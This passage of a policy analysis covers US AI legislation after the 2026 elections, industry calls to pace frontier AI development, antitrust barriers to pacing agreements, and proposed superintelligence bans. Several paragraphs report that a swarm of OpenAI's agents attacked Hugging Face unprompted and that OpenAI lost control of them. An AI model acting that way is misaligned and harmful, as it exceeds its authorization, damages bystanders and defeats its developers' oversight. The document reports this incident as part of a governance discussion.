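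The elections on November 3 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. By December 1 they had won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Their House majority is enough to pass a bill there, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would require two-thirds of each chamber.

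The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Gottheimer would have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act has the same deadline. The Senate talks will also change, because Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee.

Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in regulating frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Other Democrats have plans that could compete with these bills. Ted Lieu wants the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Mark Warner, who may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical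 standards, to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Some legislators would go further and ban or pause parts of AI development.

Democrats have not agreed on which committee should lead, either. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

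The American AI Security Act has a Republican cosponsor, and its deadline may make compulsory review easier for other Republicans to accept. But Trump disclaimed compulsory licensing in his order, and he has shown that his administration can restrict a model without a new law. Democrats who distrust him have a reason to write a clear standard and court review into any bill, but he has less reason to sign a bill that takes away his discretion.

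## Proposals to limit the pace of AI development

In 2026, some AI developers and their employees began asking for limits on how fast the most capable models improve. Unlike safety certification, a limit on pace can hold back a model that would pass a safety test. Established companies might profit from this restriction on output, as airlines did when they agreed to cut flights.

### The July letter and Amodei's two essays

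On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

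Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He proposed three steps:

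1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should limit the pace of frontier development and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse Amodei's call. He argued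 that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

Donald Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax", according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. But the voluntary accord the White House reached with AI companies in September recommended steps similar to the essay's embedded evaluators, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

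In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies. It would include risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, as well as two controls on pace. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency would set capability thresholds and could stop the training or release of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he preferred capability thresholds to limits on computing power but did not suggest values for the thresholds.

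### Who would set the pace

| Form of limit | Who decides how much development is allowed? | What happens to a newcomer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause by one firm | The firm itself | It is not bound and has time to catch up |
| Agreement among firms | The members, or an auditor they hire | It is bound only if it joins, but members have a reason to restrain it |
| Limit set by government | Congress or an agency | It depends on whether the limit covers everyone or only the leaders |

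Companies have already tried pausing alone. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted the waiting period, but set it at 14 days, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

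Outsiders have little control over a pause of this kind. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or decide when the delay should end. It accepts that the company probably moved the date, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A pause by one company can't shut out rivals, but it also doesn't slow them. For this reason, Anthropic said in June that it supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune (2026)).

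The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed an agreement under which AI developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model showed one, its developer would pause and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone found a way to control the danger. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, so that one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

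A newcomer could refuse to join and overtake the members while they waited, so the members would have a reason to put pressure on it, for example by asking a cloud company not to rent it computing power. The leading developers have close ties to such companies. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. None of the proposals calls for a boycott, but an agreement that newcomers could ignore might not last long without one.

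### Why a limit on pace differs from certification

Amodei's thresholds are close to certification, since a company could continue past one by making its model safer. The waiting period is a true limit on pace because it would apply even to a model that had passed every test. A cap on the computation used in training would also be a true limit, since better safety work would not exempt a company from it.

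Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year from customers and each spend $4 billion on a new model every 12 months, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. Each makes a profit of $6 billion a year. If they agree to build a new model only every 18 months, each keeps the same customers, its yearly spending falls to about $2.7 billion, and its profit rises to about $7.3 billion, while customers wait six months longer for each improvement.

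American, TWA and United gained in a similar way from their agreements to cut flights. A committee where AI companies discussed their training plans could also work like a trucking rate bureau, by reducing the reward for building a better model first. The airlines and truckers both had antitrust exemptions for these arrangements.

AI companies have now asked for protection too. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

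### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the justification, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement this way. Companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable would be in a much better legal position.

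Felstead points out that the firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating that would make a pause effective would also prove that the companies had made an agreement. Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. Clubic reports that he thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. This seems right if the catastrophe would otherwise destroy much of the industry, but a court would need evidence of a danger that specialists still dispute. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, pointed to the risk that companies might instead agree not to adopt safety measures. The European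 Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean their exhaust more than the law required. A joint safety standard could become an upper limit in the same way, which would be corrosive capture if the companies persuaded a regulator to adopt it.

Enforcement officials saw little need for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). But being allowed to talk about safety doesn't mean companies may agree to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that official guidance from 2014 lets companies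 share technical information about cyber threats but doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

A statute would avoid most of these problems. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, their compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy. A statute would also take the decision away from the companies that profit from it. Government approval of a private agreement is a weaker safeguard, as the CAB's approval of the airlines' agreements showed.

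### The danger from the race itself

Supporters of a limit answer that competition causes part of the harm. Suppose a company can gain $10 billion in sales from a rival by hurrying, but each company that hurries adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion. If the company bears a twentieth of that, or $1 billion, it expects to gain $9 billion by hurrying. Its rival makes the same calculation. If both hurry, neither gains sales, each bears $2 billion of expected harm, and the rest of the world bears $36 billion. Each would still lose by slowing down alone. This kind of problem is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios describes the companies' situation as one.

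This also partly answers Zuckerberg. Customers can refuse to buy a product that endangers them, but Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Testing each model separately might not solve the problem either, because every model could pass the tests of its day while companies improved their models faster than anyone could learn to control them.

Truckers and airlines also claimed that competition would ruin them, and the evidence after deregulation mostly contradicted them. But they worried chiefly about their own losses, while an AI catastrophe would mainly harm people outside the AI companies. That is a much better reason to restrain competition, if speed does increase the risk. The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but not that a slower company would have kept control. A strict test before each training run might also slow development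 enough without a separate limit on pace.

### Whether the leaders would keep their lead

In a post on X in August, Amodei said Anthropic wanted to slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", which would help challengers at the leaders' expense. Whether a limit would have this effect depends on its type.

A growth limit that applied equally to every company would preserve the current ranking. If companies could at most double their training computation each year, a leader with 8 units and a challenger with 2 would have 32 and 8 after two years of maximum growth. The challenger would still be a quarter of the leader's size, however much money it could raise.

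A waiting period that applies only to the leaders has the opposite effect and helps challengers. Suppose each company needs six months to produce a new generation of models, and the leader must also wait three months before starting the next one. In 18 months the leader produces two generations and an unrestricted challenger produces three, so a challenger that started one generation behind catches up.

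The challenger would then come under the same limit, so the law would help it catch up with the leader more than overtake it. Investors may not fund a challenger that can only hope to match the leader. Meanwhile, the leader could keep selling its existing models and signing long contracts with customers. The thresholds could be harder on the challenger than the waiting period, because it would need to do more safety work as it added capabilities. According to Parekh, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, which may be more people than a start-up employs.

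Amodei's design still protects incumbents much less than an entry licence would. It sets no limit on the number of developers and leaves companies below the frontier free to grow. Critics of his November essay mostly worried that the design would restrain Anthropic too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered the company's 14-day wait hopelessly short.

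Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports his claim that the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If Bullock is right, the lobbying fits corrosive capture better than an attempt to shut out rivals.

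### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on September 3, would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. The act defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

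A ban that applies to everyone gives nobody a licence, so no company can earn a rent from holding one. Companies could still try to influence the definition of what is banned. A developer close to the limit would want officials to decide that its model did not match human abilities, and the phrase "a broad range" leaves officials considerable room for judgement.

The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. When the pause ended, developers would need permission, so the questions about licensing would return. During the pause, companies already selling advanced models might face no new competitors, if the law let them keep selling.

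A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. It would not grant licences either, but it could preserve the leaders' advantage more directly than Amodei's waiting period, because companies that already owned large data centres could keep using them while challengers could not build their own.
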